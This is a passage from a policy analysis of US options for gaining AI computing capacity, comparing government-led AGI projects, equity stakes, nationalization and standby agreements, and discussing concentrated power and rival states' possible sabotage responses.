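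In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a program modeled on the Manhattan Project to develop artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or exceeds people at most mental work). CSIS's *The U.S. Army and a Second Manhattan Project for AI* describes the plan as centralized and state-led, with private companies working under government coordination. The commission recommended multiyear contracts for AI, cloud and data center companies, and the top rating, DX, for goods the project needed. That rating might be as useful for obtaining time on existing chips as for buying new ones.

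Security is a common reason for these plans. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) argued that China had almost certainly penetrated every leading US laboratory. If so, giving a laboratory more accelerators without first securing it could speed up China's research too. But the government could make stricter security a condition of a contract without owning the machines.

As of early December 2026, the United States has no state-run project of the kind Aschenbrenner predicted. The Genesis Mission does not qualify because it is voluntary and has a different purpose.

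### Equity stakes and nationalization

Other proposals involve public ownership of AI companies, mainly to share the wealth AI produces. In 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders argued that the public should own 50% of the large AI companies (R Street Institute, *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). In June 2026 President Trump proposed meeting 12 to 15 AI executives to discuss "giving back something to the public". He spoke of shares that could go to the American people and predicted that the public would "become very rich".

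OpenAI then reportedly offered the government a 5% stake, worth about $42.6 billion at the company's March valuation. Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026) doubted that the public would ever see the money, and suggested that companies would in effect be paying Trump not to attack them.

The government already owns parts of other companies. In 2025 the Defense Department took a 15% stake, valued at $400 million, in the rare earths producer MP Materials and a 10% stake in Trilogy Metals. According to *Assessing the Legal Bases for the Defense Department's Equity Stakes* (Press, 2026), the department never stated a legal basis for its stakes, and the likely justifications do not hold up. A large stake in an AI developer would raise the same legal objection unless Congress authorized it.

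*We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman, 2026) calls for full public ownership for a different reason. Ackerman regards AI as a weapon of mass destruction that a few rich owners should not control. His evidence includes a bill backed by Anthropic under which, by his account, regulators could block a model only if it threatened to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. He also cites an Anthropic researcher who put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. These are reasons to restrain the companies, so a government that nationalized them on this basis might well do less capabilities research than the companies do now.

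Ownership also gives the state less computing capacity than it might appear to. Half of OpenAI would cost $426 billion at the March valuation, but most of the accelerators the company uses belong to others. The same money would rent a million accelerators for almost 20 years at $2.50 an hour each.

| Option | Likely effect on research compute | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Priority for emergency users | None | It frees no machines for research |
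| Standby agreement | About half as much again for a leading developer, within a week or so | Companies have to sign in peacetime |
| Threat | Whatever the company concedes | The company has no legal shield and may refuse |
| 5% stake | None | It brings income without control |
| 50% stake | Possible, if the state uses its votes to change the company's plans | Slow, and other shareholders could sue |
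| Government-led project | Large, from pooling companies and building new sites | It needs years of funding and may alarm rivals |
| Full nationalization | A large rise or a fall, depending on the state's aims | Staff may leave, and rented chips stay with their owners |

A standby agreement is the best substitute for a requisition when the government needs computing within days. A government-led project could provide far more computing, but mainly because it would pool the companies' research chips and buy new ones. The equity proposals are about who receives the profits. A 5% stake would give the state a financial reason to leave the chips serving the chatbot's customers, because keeping those customers would bring it higher dividends.

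### Concentrated power

David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, has argued that George Orwell's *1984* is a better guide to AI's dangers than *The Terminator*. He worries that a government could use AI to monitor citizens and control the information they receive. Sacks has used this argument mostly to oppose regulation, but it also applies to some state takeovers. Officials who ran a public chatbot could read people's conversations or quietly change its answers on political subjects.

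The danger is much smaller if the state takes only empty machines for research, because the developer keeps the chatbot and its records. A standby contract could specify this separation and let outside auditors check it. The contract would not remove the worry about what the state might build with the extra computing power.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favors free markets, opposes both "hard" nationalization, meaning outright state ownership, and "soft" nationalization, such as government equity stakes. In his view, companies discover which ideas work by competing, and a government that owned part of the industry would end up choosing which firms and technical approaches to support. He would address concerns about AI through broad taxes and general regulation.

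Taxes might well be a better way to share the profits, but they would not supply accelerators during a cyberattack. Thierer's argument is more persuasive against permanent ownership than against a six-month, fixed-price contract. Even so, temporary control can outlast the emergency, as control of the railroads did after the First World War.

Ackerman would reply that a few unelected executives already hold this power. That is a fair criticism of the current arrangement, but nationalization would concentrate the power of several companies in one government. Forethought's 2024 essay *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* concludes that centralizing development would probably be a mistake, mainly because a single project would face fewer checks on its power. Merging the companies would end the race between them but might intensify the race with China. The essay also finds the effect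 on security unclear, since a single project could be better protected but would be a more attractive target.

These arguments apply much more to pooling than to requisition in general. Several developers would still be competing after the state redirected part of one developer's inference capacity, but merging their research would leave the public dependent on the good conduct of whoever runs the combined project. Separate inspectors, a fixed end date and publication of results could reduce that dependence, though classifying the project would weaken all three safeguards.

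The AI Futures Project's 2025 scenario *AI 2027* shows how far such a merger might go. In one of its two endings, the president uses the Defense Production Act to shut down the trailing US developers' advanced AI projects and sell most of their computing to the leader, a fictional company called OpenBrain. OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing rises from 20% to 50%. If OpenBrain devoted the same share of its computing to research before and after, *m* would be 2.5 and, with β = 0.5, *s* would be about 1.6.

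The scenario is fictional and does not show that the law permits this. Forcing rival companies to end their research and sell their machines to a competitor would stretch Title I much further than the Pentagon's demand to Anthropic. A president would probably need either a new act of Congress or companies that would rather sell than resist.

### How rivals might respond

A national AI project could also provoke the country it was meant to outpace. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang argued that great powers would try to stop one another from gaining a decisive lead in AI. They wrote that a rival would first spy on the project, then sabotage it with cyberattacks, and might eventually bomb its data centers. They called this standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction",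 by analogy with nuclear deterrence, and criticized the proposed Manhattan Project for AI for assuming that China would accept the result.

One reply is that private companies are already racing toward the same capabilities, so a rival that fears a decisive lead has reason to act whoever runs the project. Sabotage is also risky, because the attacker might misjudge how advanced the project is or start a war over a lead of only a few weeks. In the worked example, a six-month requisition gains at most about 1.4 months of progress, which seems too little to justify bombing a data center.

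Foreign governments, however, unable to see that calculation, would see a popular chatbot lose most of its capacity overnight while soldiers guarded the building, and might fear that an AI breakthrough was coming. The government could lower the risk by announcing the purpose and the end date, and by using as few machines as the emergency required. Annual exercises under a standby agreement would also help, because foreign observers would have seen machines transferred before without a breakthrough following. These measures would do little to reassure a rival if the stated purpose was to win the race to superintelligence.
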